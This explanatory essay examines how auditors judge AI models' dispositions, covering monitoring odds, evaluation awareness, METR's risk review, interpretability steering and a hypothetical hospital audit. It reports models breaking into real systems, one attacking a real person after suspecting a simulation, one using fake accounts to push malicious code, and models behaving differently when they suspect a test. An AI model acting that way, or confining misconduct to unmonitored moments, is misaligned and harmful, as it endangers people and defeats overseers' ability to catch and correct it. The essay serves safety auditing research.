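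The argument about monitoring is that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably need many attempts, and its overseers would need to catch only one. If monitors have a 0.3 probability of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the model acts only where no monitor is watching, the chance is zero however many times it tries. So the argument assumes that the model is not disposed to limit its attempts to unmonitored situations.

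thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct in time. It learned that models had broken into real systems only after an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back through about 141,000 test transcripts. Even that search missed some transcripts, including a fourth break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The wider scan is good evidence that there were few other incidents of this kind, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would catch the next one while it was happening.

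### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review of the misalignment argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

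METR's reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. According to METR, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication.

METR's reasoning relies more on the second number in the table of imaginary models than on the first. Two groups can therefore agree that a model poses little risk but have very different opinions of its character, because a model that is unable to do harm doesn't necessarily have good values.

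The reason for the agreement matters most when the next model arrives. A more capable successor may also be safe if risk is low because the current model cares about people and later training preserves that concern. But if risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the conclusion will stop holding as capabilities improve. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview already suggests this. Although the company considered it the best-aligned model it had trained, it judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

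### When a model suspects a test

A claim about a model's disposition has to cover situations where nobody is testing the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes such claims harder to support. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

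Suppose auditors run some tests and see no misconduct. With *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the model suspects a test 96% of the time and might behave differently when it doesn't, only 4% of the runs tell the auditors about its unsuspecting behaviour:

| Tests without misconduct | Highest failure rate, using every test | Tests without suspicion | Highest failure rate, using only those |
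|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 40 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 400 | 0.7% |

Even with 100 perfect results, the auditors couldn't rule out that the model misbehaves about half the time when it doesn't suspect a test. This estimate is pessimistic, because a model may suspect a test without being convinced, and may behave as it always does even when it notices one. If the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, its good behaviour in tests would also be more likely to carry over.

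Auditors need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. For the finished Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts from its behavioural audit and had a judge score each one for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts reached this score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. AISI's 96% is a broader measure because it includes cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test but may not have acted on the thought.

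Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. It may refuse more than it normally would, making it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 suspected a simulation and attacked a real person, so its suspicion may have made it behave worse. An auditor therefore can't correct test results by assuming that the model's true behaviour is a little worse.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested in this setting, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Comparing old and new models only on runs where they showed similar levels of suspicion that they were being tested would help settle this, although there might be very few such runs.

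Auditors can also try to reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did in their audit of Mythos Preview by inhibiting internal representations of being evaluated. If a model misbehaves more when it is less suspicious, its good behaviour partly depended on the suspicion. This is probably the most useful evidence that steering can currently provide about a model's dispositions. But as with ablating a refusal direction, the auditors are observing an altered model, and the change might affect something besides suspicion, such as how carefully the model reads its instructions.

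Such audits may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### What developers and regulators want to know

Some interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems.

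*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how simple steering worked better than more complex methods when Anthropic studied evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model. Neel Nanda suggested in an interview with Wiblin earlier that year that identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time would be valuable if researchers combined it with other techniques.

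A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely predict what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and might never have begun their work if they had needed to.

The pragmatic approach has clear advantages for auditors. They can test whether a direction helps predict refusals in a new setting, which is a good proxy task, and success would directly support a claim about the model's dispositions. A claim about its values is harder to test this way, because even a nearly complete list of active concepts wouldn't show why the model refused. Researchers would also need to know how the concepts affect one another, which is closer to what the more ambitious programme hoped to discover.

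Regulators mostly want to know about dispositions too. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess the most capable models for systemic risks. The chapter's list of possible sources of these risks includes model propensities such as misalignment with human intent or values, lawlessness, and harmful resistance to having goals changed. Signatories also agree to list the topics on which they intend the model to refuse.

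Most of these propensities are patterns of behaviour that an auditor could test without deciding what the model cares about. "Misalignment with human values" is more ambiguous, because it could mean that a model acts against people's values or that it has bad values of its own. The first reading is much easier to assess. On either reading, neither a refusal direction nor a list of topics that the model is meant to refuse would be enough to assess it.

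### Wording an audit report

The following table gives the evidence an auditor would need for each claim about refusal, along with wording that the evidence would and wouldn't justify:

| Claim | Evidence required | Justified wording | Wording that overreaches | Grounds for retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Removing the direction reduces refusals, adding it causes them, and random directions of the same size do neither | "In the formats we tested, this direction helps to cause refusals" | "We have found the reason the model refuses" | The effect fails to appear on new requests, or random directions match it |
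| Content | The direction responds when only the likely harm changes, and hardly responds when only the wording does; refusals follow the same pattern | "In matched requests, the direction tracked likely harm better than alarming language" | "The model understands that harm is wrong" | Harmless requests with alarming wording activate it as strongly as harmful ones |
| Disposition | Predictions hold in settings kept out of the original tests, including work with tools and runs with little suspicion of a test | "We expect refusal rates of about this level in settings like these" | "The model will refuse harmful requests" | Refusals fall well below the prediction in a covered setting, or whenever suspicion is low |
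| Value | The same assessment of harm affects advice, plans and unprompted warnings, responds to reasons, and predicts behaviour better than a learned rule would | "Across these tasks, concern for people explains the model's behaviour better than the alternatives we tested" | "The model cares about people" | A simpler rule predicts the behaviour equally well, or the model often recognises serious harm to people and causes it anyway |

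Suppose a hospital asks auditors to examine a model it wants to use for ordering drugs. All the numbers here are invented. The auditors find a refusal direction. Removing it lowers the model's refusal rate on 200 harmful requests from 94% to 3%, and adding it raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 91%. Removing or adding random directions has almost no effect. The auditors can claim that the direction mediates refusal, but only in the formats they used.

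They then write 60 pairs of questions about lethal doses. In each pair, one user hints at poisoning somebody and the other is treating an overdose. The direction is about equally active on both, and the model refuses to answer 70% of the overdose questions. The auditors therefore can't conclude that the direction tracks harm, but they could conclude that it responds to questions about lethal doses if it is much less active on questions about ordinary doses.

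When the auditors connect the model to a copy of the hospital's ordering system, its refusal rate on the harmful tasks falls to 61%, and its reasoning mentions a possible test in nine runs out of ten. They should report the refusal rates for conversation and for ordering separately, and state that they have too few runs without such a mention to predict what the model would do on a ward. The hospital should give the 61% refusal rate more weight than anything the auditors found inside the model.

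Finally, the auditors ask the model to format 40 spreadsheets that each contain a dangerous dose. It warns them about 31. With the refusal direction removed, it still warns them about 30, so the warnings don't seem to depend on that direction. The auditors also try 40 spreadsheets with a harmless mistake, such as a misspelled ward name, and the model points out 33 of those. It may therefore warn about doses because it values patients' safety, or just because it is good at spotting errors. To separate the two explanations, the auditors could put a misspelling and a dangerous dose in the same spreadsheet and give the model room to mention only one.
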